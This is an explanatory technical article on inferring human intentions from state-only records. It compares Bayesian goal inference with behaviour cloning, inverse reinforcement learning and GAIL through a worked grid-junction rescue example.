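# Inferring human intentions without seeing human actions, compared with inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning

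## What is recorded and what has to be estimated

Intention inference means working out what a person is trying to do from a record of their behaviour. Robots need it when they work with people who do not tell them their plans. *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people and robots searching for victims, treating the injured and evacuating unsafe areas after a natural disaster. The robot can see where a human colleague moves but is not told what the colleague has chosen to do. If the colleague is on the way to evacuate a building, the robot should treat the injured, and vice versa.

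Two established families of methods learn from watching people. Imitation learning produces a rule that copies demonstrated behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, expressed as a numerical score. The standard versions of both start from a record of situations paired with what the person did in each. The rescue robot has a record of the situations but not of the person's actions. What it can still learn depends on what it has to estimate and how much it assumes about the world and the person.

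### States, actions and what links them

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as a person's position on a map and the tasks already finished. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly as the smallest set of variables that, together with all later inputs, determines how the system will evolve, however it arrived there. By this definition, a position alone is not a full state if the colleague's next move also depends on whether someone has already cleared the east wing. Lin and colleagues therefore add to the positions a digit for each task, which changes from 0 to 1 when either partner finishes it. Engineers also leave out details they don't need. Position, orientation and velocity may be enough to model a car driving through a city, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, while a racing team would want the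 tyres and suspension as well.

An *action* is what the person does at one moment, such as choosing a direction, pressing a key or sending a muscle command. States and actions are easy to confuse because one usually follows from the other. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates the difference with golf. The state includes the current hole, the score and the position of the ball, while the action is the choice of club and type of shot. Someone who finds the ball in a bunker knows the state but not which club and type of shot put it there.

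The distinction is harder to see in robotics. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) describes a person teaching a robot by moving its arm through a task by hand. The joint angles are states, the torques (turning forces) at the joints are actions, and the robot's sensors record both. An online video of a person doing the same task contains only states, because it doesn't show the person's muscle commands.

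The *transition model*, usually written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and action a. In some worlds every action has exactly one result, but in others the same action can lead to different states. For example, a rescuer crossing rubble may try to go east but stumble a step north. A *state-only record*, which contains the sequence of states but not the actions, would include the step north but not the attempt to go east. Most methods also assume the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

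### Policies, rewards and goals

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. It describes how someone behaves but not why.

A *reward function* represents why a person acts as they do. It assigns a numerical score to states or actions, and the working assumption is that the person tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the simulated maze that Lin and colleagues use for their experiments, each finished task adds 100 and each step subtracts 2, so the best behaviour is to finish everything quickly. Most formulations also include *discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ ranges from 0, where only the immediate reward matters, to 1, where delay makes no difference. Lin and colleagues set γ to 0.95 when they compute the human's best policy, so a reward of 100 ten steps away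 counts for about 60 now.

Because the person maximises total reward, the best action at a single step can look like a mistake. A rescuer may walk away from a trapped victim because the only door is round the corner. Given a reward function and a transition model, a planning algorithm can work out the best action in every state, including such detours. Inverse methods work backwards from the behaviour to the reward that would explain it.

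Here, a *goal* or *intention* means the one item on a known list that the person is currently pursuing. In *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, a review of the field, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024) found that other writers use these words more loosely, to mean anything from a strategy to a choice of object to a preference. The narrow meaning is practical because a goal of this kind translates directly into a reward function. Baker and colleagues do this in their mazes by penalizing each move in proportion to its length until the agent reaches its goal. A different goal therefore gives a different reward function over the same maze.

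Translating a reward function into a goal works less well. The reward function can include a rescuer's preference for a long dry corridor over a short flooded one, but the name of a destination leaves that out. Lin and colleagues observe that imitation learning and IRL treat the human's policy and reward as fixed and learn them from many demonstrations. A rescuer's goal, however, can change within a minute, for instance when a task turns out to be more dangerous than it looked.

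### Prior and posterior

Often several goals could explain the same movement, so the sensible output is a probability for each of them. The *prior* is the set of probabilities before any observation, and the *posterior* is the set afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(goal | observations) ∝ P(observations | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means that one scales the results to add up to 1. The last term is the prior. The term before it is the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing this movement if the person had that goal. The likelihood is the hard part because calculating it requires a *human model*, an assumed rule for how a person's goal leads to their actions and how often they err.

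In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, sixteen participants watched dots, introduced as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes containing three lettered goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. As long as the path was close to the shortest route to both A and B, the ratings for A and B stayed similar. Once the dot moved one step past the obstacle in the maze, towards A or towards B, the ratings clearly favoured that goal. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2007) reports an experiment of the same design with 100 clips, in which the model's posterior over goals had a correlation of 0.96 with the average human rating.

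This is good evidence about how people interpret movement, but weaker evidence that the same calculation would find a real rescuer's goal, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and told participants in advance that each alien was heading for a goal. Bayesian methods also depend heavily on the researcher's modelling choices and assumed prior, as Hoffman and colleagues warn.

### Sorting the methods

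Two questions decide which method applies. What does the record contain? And what does the observer want to know?

The most informative records consist of *state-action pairs*, each a state together with the action the person took in it. A sequence of states, which is what the rescue robot has, is less informative. The least informative record is a single state, a snapshot of a place where people have been active.

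What the observer needs to estimate depends on its job. A robot that will take over the search needs a policy. A robot going to a building where nobody has given a demonstration is better off with a reward function, because it can use that to make a new plan. If the robot only has to avoid duplicating its colleague's task, knowing the colleague's current goal is enough.

| In the record | To obtain a policy | To obtain a reward function | To obtain the current goal |
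|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | Behaviour cloning | Standard IRL | Inverse planning from observed actions |
| A sequence of states | State-only imitation learning | State-only reward inference | Goal inference with a transition model and a human model |
| A single state | Indirectly: infer a reward, then plan | Reward inference from one snapshot | Ranking goals by distance |

The first two cells of the top row hold the textbook methods. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the recorded action from the state. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the third cell, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a method that infers an agent's goal and beliefs about the world by inverting a model of how the agent plans. Its formula starts from the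 agent's actions and sums over the possible states of the world, the reverse of the rescue robot's problem. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) falls between two columns because its method recovers several reward functions and also estimates which one was active at each step of a demonstration. It needs the actions because it scores each candidate intention partly by how well that intention explains the expert's action.

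In the middle row, state-only imitation learns a policy from material such as video or motion capture. The goal cell in that row contains the 2007 model of Baker and colleagues, whose formula takes a sequence of states, and Lin and colleagues' method for the rescue problem. In the bottom row, reward can be inferred from a single state because people's earlier actions leave traces in a place. The crudest method in the table ranks goals by distance, treating those nearer the person as more likely targets. Lin and colleagues use a version of it as a baseline but object that it ignores the path the person took.

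Most standard versions of IRL and imitation learning require actions, but the two fields as a whole do not, contrary to a common summary. Lin and colleagues are careful to write "most" when they contrast these fields with their own method. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys the literature on imitation from states alone, and Torabi and colleagues cite examples from as early as 2002.

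Still, a method that does without actions in one place usually needs other data instead. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, interprets behaviour recorded only as observations, which may be arbitrarily far from optimal. Its training data must include samples of the correct rewards, so that a model can learn which behaviour goes with which reward. A related method in the same paper learns a policy instead of a reward, and its training data include samples of the actions the person intended.

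Goal inference is closely related to IRL, although the two have separate columns. Baker and colleagues use "inverse planning" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as names for the same idea. Goal inference and IRL differ in how many reward functions they consider. A typical IRL method writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled or danger, and looks for the weights that best explain the behaviour, so it has infinitely many candidates. In goal inference, someone lists the candidates beforehand. Three lettered goals in a maze are three reward functions, and the observer only has to compare them. A few steps of movement can be enough for that, whereas general IRL would need many demonstrations. However, the probabilities over the list must add up to 1, so a rescuer heading somewhere unlisted will still appear to be pursuing one of the listed goals.

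The difference between the top two rows can also be small. Baker and colleagues conditioned the posterior on states in their 2007 paper and on actions in their 2009 paper. This makes little difference in their mazes, where every move succeeds and an observer can therefore infer the action from the change of position. When moves can fail, the observer can't always infer the action from the states, so the two kinds of record are no longer equivalent.

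### A junction with two goals

For example, a person stands on a square of a grid, with goal A due east and goal B due north. They are pursuing one of the two goals, and at each moment they choose north, south, east or west.

The transition model has one parameter, z. A person moves in the chosen direction with probability z and slips to each of the two perpendicular sides with probability (1 − z)/2. Someone who chooses east moves one square east with probability z, one square north with probability (1 − z)/2 and one square south with the same probability, but never moves west. Lin and colleagues use this rule in their own maze, with z at 0.95 and 0.025 for each side.

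The human model also has one parameter, the *rationality rate* q. With probability q the person deliberately takes the best action for their goal. Otherwise they pick one of the available actions at random, and the random pick may happen to be the best one. With n actions to choose from, the rule is:

- probability of the best action: q + (1 − q)/n
- probability of each other action: (1 − q)/n

With q = 0.8 and four directions, the best action has probability 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85, and each of the others has 0.05. A person therefore chooses east with probability 0.85 when heading for A, and north with the same probability when heading for B. The person never errs if q = 1 and moves at random, whatever their goal, if q = 0. In their 2024 paper, Lin and colleagues call q the human's confidence. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, a follow-up by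 Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), renames it the low-level rationality rate, where "low-level" refers to single actions rather than the choice of task.

The rule with q makes a harmless detour exactly as likely as a step in the worst direction. The main alternative, which Baker and colleagues use and Lin and colleagues also offer, is the *Boltzmann* model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with the total reward the person can expect after taking it. Mistakes that lose a lot of reward are therefore rarer than mistakes that lose little. Both models assume that the person's choice depends only on where they are now and what they want, not on how they got there. The junction example uses the rule with q, which is easier to follow by hand.

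The robot at the junction knows z, q and the positions of A and B. After each move, it records the square the person is standing on, but not the direction they chose.

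## Learning a policy or a reward from state-action pairs

Suppose the robot at the junction can also record the direction its colleague chooses, because the colleague now steers a small vehicle that logs each joystick command. A single logged "east" is strong evidence that the colleague is heading for A. The human model gives east a probability of 0.85 if the colleague is heading for A and 0.05 if they are heading for B, so with equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.85/(0.85 + 0.05), or about 0.94.

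Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from each state, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains why the person chose those actions.

### Copying the recorded action

Behaviour cloning fits a policy π_θ, where θ stands for adjustable parameters such as the weights of a neural network. For each recorded pair, the training program takes the probability that the policy currently gives to the recorded action and computes minus its logarithm. The loss is the sum over all pairs:

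L(θ) = − Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

A policy that gives the recorded action a probability of 0.85 adds 0.16 to the loss, while one that gives it 0.05 adds 3.0. Training changes θ to lower the total loss. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, the predicted probabilities approach the frequencies of the recorded actions.

The formula contains no transition model, reward or discount factor, and it does not represent what the person wants. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that cloning is supervised learning and requires no assumption that the recorded actions are optimal.

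However, the clone also copies mistakes. If the colleague picks a wrong direction 15% of the time on the way to A, so will the clone. Mixed goals cause a worse problem. If half the demonstrations went to A and half to B, and the state doesn't include the goal, the clone learns to choose east with probability 0.45 and north with probability 0.45, which none of the demonstrators did.

Another weakness is that the clone's errors can compound when it acts on its own, because the record covers only the states that the demonstrator visited. A small error takes the clone slightly outside those states, where it has fewer examples to go by and is more likely to err again. Statisticians call this mismatch between the training data and the situations the clone meets later *covariate shift*. Ho and Ermon (2016) write in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that, because of this shift, cloning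 tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

The clone's errors can compound quickly. If it errs with probability 0.01 at each step of a 100-step task and always recovers immediately, it makes one wrong step on average. If it never recovers from its first error, it spends an average of 37 steps off course. Without recovery, the average for a 50-step task is 11, so doubling the task's length more than triples the number of steps off course. Real systems fall somewhere between immediate recovery and no recovery.

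Ho and Ermon argue that IRL avoids this problem because it scores whole *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) instead of fitting one decision at a time. A robot with a reward function can also plan its way back from a state that nobody demonstrated, if the reward is accurate there.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with an idealised case in which the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy and the demonstrator never errs. Let a* be the action that the demonstrator takes in state s, and let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from s onwards. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to a better expected future:

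Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

Each sum runs over the possible next states s′. The immediate reward doesn't appear because it is the same whichever action the person takes in s. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, includes this step in deriving the condition. The recorded action determines which side of the inequality must be larger. Since V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, every inequality is linear in them, and a standard linear programme can search for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities.

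A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies all the inequalities. Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the rewards that satisfy them, one under which deviating from the recorded actions loses as much reward as possible. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe adding an upper bound on the reward and a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. These rules produce a simple reward, but they do not guarantee that it is the demonstrator's. The inequalities also make no allowance for mistakes, so a single wrong action in the record can rule out the reward that the person was pursuing.

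### Allowing for imperfect behaviour

Later methods use a weighted sum of features as the reward, written θ·f, where f might include metres of flooded corridor and θ now stands for the weights. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed that the learner should match the demonstrator's average feature totals. If the colleague's routes average 40 metres of flooded corridor and 100 metres of dry corridor, and the robot's routes do too, then both collect the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. This follows from the reward being linear in the features, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

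However, many different policies can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with the principle of maximum entropy: of all the probability distributions over paths that match the totals, take the one that is otherwise the most uncertain. When every action has exactly one result, that distribution is

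P(path | θ) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. A mistaken turn is then improbable but not impossible.

To find the weights, an algorithm starts from a guess, computes how often the resulting model would visit each state, and compares the model's feature totals with the demonstrator's. If the model's paths go through more flooded corridor than the demonstrator's, the algorithm lowers the weight on flooding and repeats the process. Every round requires planning with the transition model. Rawat and Rust note that solving a large decision problem even once is hard, and that IRL requires solving it repeatedly.

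Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on data from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. To their knowledge, this was the largest IRL problem at the time. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. The states were over 300,000 road segments, the actions were 900,000 transitions between segments at intersections, and 22 features described each route. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on 7,403 trips, giving it the start and destination of each.

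| Model | Share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Action-based model (Boltzmann) | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned reward helped, but a model that simply predicted the fastest route came within seven percentage points on distance.

The drivers did no extra work to supply the actions, since the receivers recorded only positions. The researchers fitted those positions to the road map with a *particle filter*, which tracks many possible locations and discards those that new readings contradict. Because the model of the road network was deterministic, two successive road segments determined the transition between them. The state-action pairs in this well-known IRL experiment therefore came from a record of states. Rawat and Rust describe a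 later, much larger application of the same approach. Its IRL model has 360 million parameters, was estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality globally by 16–24%.

The action-based model in the table applies the Boltzmann model from the junction example to one choice at a time. Ziebart and colleagues compare it with their maximum entropy IRL using an example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-based model, the driver first chooses between the separate route and the shared stretch, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

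The 2008 method handles random transitions only approximately. It multiplies the formula for a path by the probability of each transition along it and assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that a model of this form can overvalue risky actions. It scores an action by the logarithm of the average of exp(V), which the best outcome dominates. For example, an action with a 10% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and a 90% chance of leading to one worth −10 has an expected value of −8. The formula gives about 7.7, so the model would rank this action above a certain 5.

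*Maximum causal entropy* IRL removes the distortion. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts, the randomness of the world and the randomness of the person's choices given the current state. The causal version maximises only the second part, so a risky action earns no bonus for having an uncertain outcome. The resulting policy satisfies three equations:

- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
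- V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over the actions
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking an action now and continuing with the same policy, and V is a smoothed version of the largest Q. Economists derived the same equations from *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which people always choose what is best for them but respond to momentary influences the observer can't see. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts predict identical data with suitable scaling. Recorded actions can therefore show how often a person departs from the usual choice, but not whether those departures are mistakes.

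### What cancels in the posterior

*Bayesian IRL* keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of choosing one. It needs the likelihood of the whole record under each candidate R:

P(record | R) = P(s₀) × Π π_R(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The product Π runs over the recorded steps and covers both of the factors that follow it. The first, π_R, is the probability of the recorded action under the policy that R implies. The second is the transition model, and it doesn't depend on R, because what happens after someone pushes a joystick east doesn't depend on why they pushed it. The transition factors and the starting probability P(s₀) are therefore the same for every candidate. They cancel when Bayes' rule scales the results to add up to 1, which leaves

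P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × Π π_R(aₜ | sₜ)

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, omit the transition terms from their likelihood for this reason.

Suppose the colleague pushes the joystick east at the junction but the vehicle slips north. With z at 0.95, a slip to that side has probability 0.025. The likelihood is 0.85 × 0.025 = 0.02125 if the goal is A and 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.00125 if it is B, a ratio of 17 to 1. If the vehicle had gone east, the likelihoods would have been 0.8075 and 0.0475, again 17 to 1. The posterior for A is therefore 0.94 whether or not the vehicle slips. Without the joystick log, the robot would have to add up the probabilities of every joystick direction that could have led to a step north, and the transition terms would no longer cancel.

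Although the transition model cancels out when the observer compares candidates, the observer still needs it to calculate π_R for each one. For example, the direct way east might run along a ledge, with a drop to the south. The best action for reaching A is east if slips are rare, but north if they are common, so as to cross further from the edge. An observer who underestimates how common slips are would take the detour as evidence for B.

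That calculation made early Bayesian IRL slow. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the approach in 2007 with a sampling method that had to solve the planning problem once for each reward it tried. As late as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

Bajgar and colleagues avoid the repeated planning by estimating the optimal Q-values first. The optimal Q-value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Their human model is again Boltzmann, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where a larger β means fewer errors. Given the Q-values, a single subtraction yields the reward:

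R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × the expected value of the largest Q* in the next state

The expectation still depends on the transitions, but in continuous environments the method estimates it from next states sampled from trajectories, so the observer needs examples of what followed each action rather than an explicit model of the transitions. Bajgar and colleagues applied the method to grid worlds, a simulated lunar lander, a highway simulator and two Atari games. It is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels. Its posterior also shows where the reward is most uncertain, and so where another demonstration would help most.

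### Matching how often each pair occurs

If the robot needs only a policy, estimating a reward first may be an expensive detour. Ho and Ermon found a way round it by comparing *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state s and takes each action a there, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, and dividing each entry by the sum of the entries for its state recovers that policy. For example, if the entries for a junction are 1.7 for east and 0.1 for each of the other three directions, the policy chooses east with probability 1.7/2.0, or 0.85.

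Ho and Ermon proved that two procedures lead to the same policy. One runs maximum causal entropy IRL and then trains a policy on the resulting reward by *reinforcement learning* (improving by trial and error). The other searches directly for a high-entropy policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. If IRL places no restriction or penalty on the reward, the two occupancy measures are equal.

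An exact match is undesirable with a limited record, because most state-action pairs never occur in it and the learner would have to avoid them all. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) therefore uses a softer comparison. It trains a classifier D(s, a) to output a number near 1 for the demonstrator's pairs and near 0 for the learner's. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the classifier's objective as

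maximise E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E stands for an average over the pairs that each of them produces. Training repeats three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment or a simulator, and the program records its state-action pairs.
2. The classifier practises telling these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the classifier mistakes more of its pairs for the demonstrator's.

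*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the procedure as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures minus a multiple of the policy's entropy. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical.

GAIL addresses the compounding errors of behaviour cloning by training the learner on the states that its own mistakes lead to. If the learner drifts off course, the classifier can easily distinguish its state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, which gives the policy a signal to return. GAIL doesn't require an explicit transition model, but unlike behaviour cloning, which needs only recorded demonstrations, it requires the learner to act in the environment repeatedly. This is a serious obstacle if the environment is a collapsing building.

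GAIL also does not produce a usable reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify it as IRL for this reason. If training succeeds completely, the classifier's best output is one half for every state-action pair, and this constant contains no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

### Why the actions don't determine the reward

Even unlimited state-action pairs don't determine a unique reward function. For example, in a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward with a discount factor γ of 0.95 raises every policy's total discounted reward by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the best policy stays the best. This doesn't hold for tasks that end at the goal, where a large enough bonus for every step would make it worthwhile to delay reaching the goal.

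*Potential shaping* is a more general way to change the reward without changing behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and define a new reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × the expected value of Φ in the next state

Suppose that Φ is 10 at the junction and 0 everywhere else, and that γ is 0.95. Stepping onto the junction now lowers the reward by 9.5. Leaving it on the next step raises the reward by 10, which discounting reduces to 9.5. The two changes cancel, so the colleague has no reason to change route. But someone who read the new reward literally would conclude that the colleague dislikes arriving at junctions and likes leaving them.

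Kang presents a theorem on the extent of the ambiguity, crediting economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and later work on IRL. For a given transition model and discount factor, two rewards produce the same maximum causal entropy policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the same freedom in terms of values. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any choice of values V(s), exactly one reward produces both. On a map with 100 squares and four directions, a reward has 400 entries. The policy puts only 300 independent constraints on them, because the four probabilities at each square must add up to 1, so 100 degrees of freedom remain.

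This matters little if the robot only has to predict its colleague in the same building, but a great deal if it uses the reward in another building, which was the main reason for wanting a reward rather than a policy. The extra terms cancel only under the original transitions, so where a door is blocked or the floor is slippery, two rewards that explained the record equally well can lead to different routes. Gleave and Toyer add that rewards can also differ in ways that change the best policy, but only in states that no demonstration reached.

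### Data and assumptions that narrow the set

The most drastic remedy is to list the candidates beforehand, as goal inference does. The observer then can't confuse "go to A" with a shaped version of it that isn't on the list. Methods that estimate a reward without such a list need some other additional information.

Magnac and Thesmar assumed that the observer knows the reward of one *anchor action* in every state. Kang illustrates this with a model of bus engine replacement, in which the price of a new engine is known. The policy shows how much better or worse every other action is than the anchor, and the anchor's known reward fixes the overall level. It is hard to think of a rescuer's action whose reward the robot would know in every state. If the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards of the other actions will be too.

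Watching people in more than one environment is often more realistic. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing two demonstrators with the same reward but different transition models or discount factors can determine that reward up to a constant. The two environments must differ enough that no shaping term, apart from a constant, leaves behaviour unchanged in both. The method also requires a second set of recorded actions and the assumption that both people want the same thing.

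*Adversarial IRL* is meant to recover the reward from a single environment. Its classifier resembles GAIL's but has separate parts for the reward and the potential Φ. Kang shows that such a classifier, even when perfectly trained, recovers only the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which a good behaviour clone already provides. Extracting the reward from these probabilities requires four further conditions: the reward depends only on the state, every action has exactly one result, the demonstrations cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum. A vehicle that slips on rubble violates the second condition. Asking people which of two behaviours they prefer can also avoid the ambiguity, but Gleave and Toyer warn that this takes them more mental effort.

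Several imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their own limit. Adding a demonstrator either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged, so even people who are far from optimal can contribute if they are good at different things.

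They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move a walker to another square. In one experiment, each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and the researchers recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each. They measured error as the gap, under the recovered reward, between the best behaviour for that reward and the best behaviour for the true reward, averaged over 20 random maps. When the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, their method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum entropy method fits one reward to all the data together, and most demonstrators ignored most portals, so it learned little about the portals' value.

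A second experiment used a small language model and five simulated demonstrators, each competent with one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score ranked the correct sequence of tool calls above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL and the 50% expected from a constant score.

Collecting the actions took almost no effort here because a program chose them. The researchers also knew what each demonstrator could and couldn't do. With human operators, someone would have to log every command and set a limit on how far each operator falls short. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous limit and tightening it while checking performance. If the limit is too tight for even one operator, the method can discard the correct reward.

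## Checking whether the states reveal the missing actions

Even if nobody logged the commands, the states may give them away. Someone who moves one square east across a dry, level floor almost certainly chose to go east. If every step is that clear, the observer can fill in the missing actions and use the methods for state-action pairs. Otherwise it needs a method that works from states alone. Three questions help to decide between the two:

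- Does each transition have only one possible cause?
- Does the observer know the transition model?
- Does the record contain a state for every decision the person made?

### The action behind a transition

An *inverse dynamics model* gives the probability of each action, given the state before it and the state after it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, define it as

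P(a | s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(s′ | s, b) π(b | s)

where the sum runs over every available action b. This is Bayes' rule with the policy as the prior. The numerator multiplies the probability that action a would cause this transition by the probability that this person would choose a. The same transition can therefore point to different actions, depending on who made it.

Suppose the robot at the junction sees someone move one square east. Either they chose east, which succeeds with probability z, or they chose north or south and slipped east, which happens with probability (1 − z)/2 for either choice.

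If the mover is an explorer who picks all four directions equally often, the policy cancels out of the formula. With z at 0.95, the probability that the explorer chose east is 0.95. Someone heading north to B is different, because they choose north with probability 0.85 and east with only 0.05. The three possible causes then have these weights:

- chose east and succeeded: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- chose north and slipped: 0.025 × 0.85 = 0.02125
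- chose south and slipped: 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125

The weights add up to 0.07, so the probability that this person chose east is 0.0475/0.07, or 0.68. On loose rubble, with z at 0.55, the difference is much larger.

| Who moved east | z | Chose east | Chose north | Chose south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random explorer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Person heading north | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
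| Random explorer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Person heading north | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

On the rubble, a person heading north who ends up one square east most likely chose north and slipped.

A robot can learn an inverse dynamics model by trying actions at random, then use it to label a person's steps. On the rubble, such a robot would label every step with the direction of movement. For people heading north, the label "east" would be wrong 88% of the time. These people move north on 49% of their steps, east and west on 23% each, and south on 5%. Behaviour cloning on the robot's labels would therefore produce a policy that chooses north 49% of the time instead of 85%. More exploration wouldn't help, because the robot's model is already exactly right for a random explorer. Yang and colleagues point out that the correct inverse dynamics model depends on the policy the learner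 is trying to find.

### Inverse dynamics disagreement

Yang and colleagues also worked out how much an imitator loses by comparing only states. They measured differences with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, written D(P ‖ Q). It is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes that follow P, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Let ρ_π be the occupancy measure of the learner and ρ_E that of the demonstrator. If both have the same transition model, then

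D(ρ_π(s, a) ‖ ρ_E(s, a)) − D(ρ_π(s, s′) ‖ ρ_E(s, s′)) = D(ρ_π(a | s, s′) ‖ ρ_E(a | s, s′))

The first term compares how often the learner and the demonstrator take each action in each state, as GAIL does. The second compares how often they make each transition, which is the only comparison possible when the record contains only states. The right-hand side is the *inverse dynamics disagreement*, the divergence between their inverse dynamics models.

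The proof factors the frequency of each triple (s, a, s′) in two ways. The first multiplies the frequency of the pair (s, a) by the transition probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability is the same for learner and demonstrator, so it cancels from the ratio of their frequencies, and the divergence over triples equals the divergence over state-action pairs. The second multiplies the frequency of the transition (s, s′) by the probability of the action given that transition. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the divergence over triples also equals the transition divergence plus the inverse dynamics disagreement. Setting the two results equal gives the theorem.

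Because a divergence is never negative, a learner that matches the demonstrator's state-action pairs also matches the transitions. But a learner can match the transitions and still choose different actions.

For a single step from the junction, with the random explorer as the learner and the person heading north as the demonstrator, the terms are:

| z | State-action divergence | Transition divergence | Inverse dynamics disagreement |
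|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.745 | 0.156 |
| 0.55 | 0.901 | 0.276 | 0.625 |

The two policies differ by the same amount in every row, but on the rubble less than a third of that difference shows up in the states.

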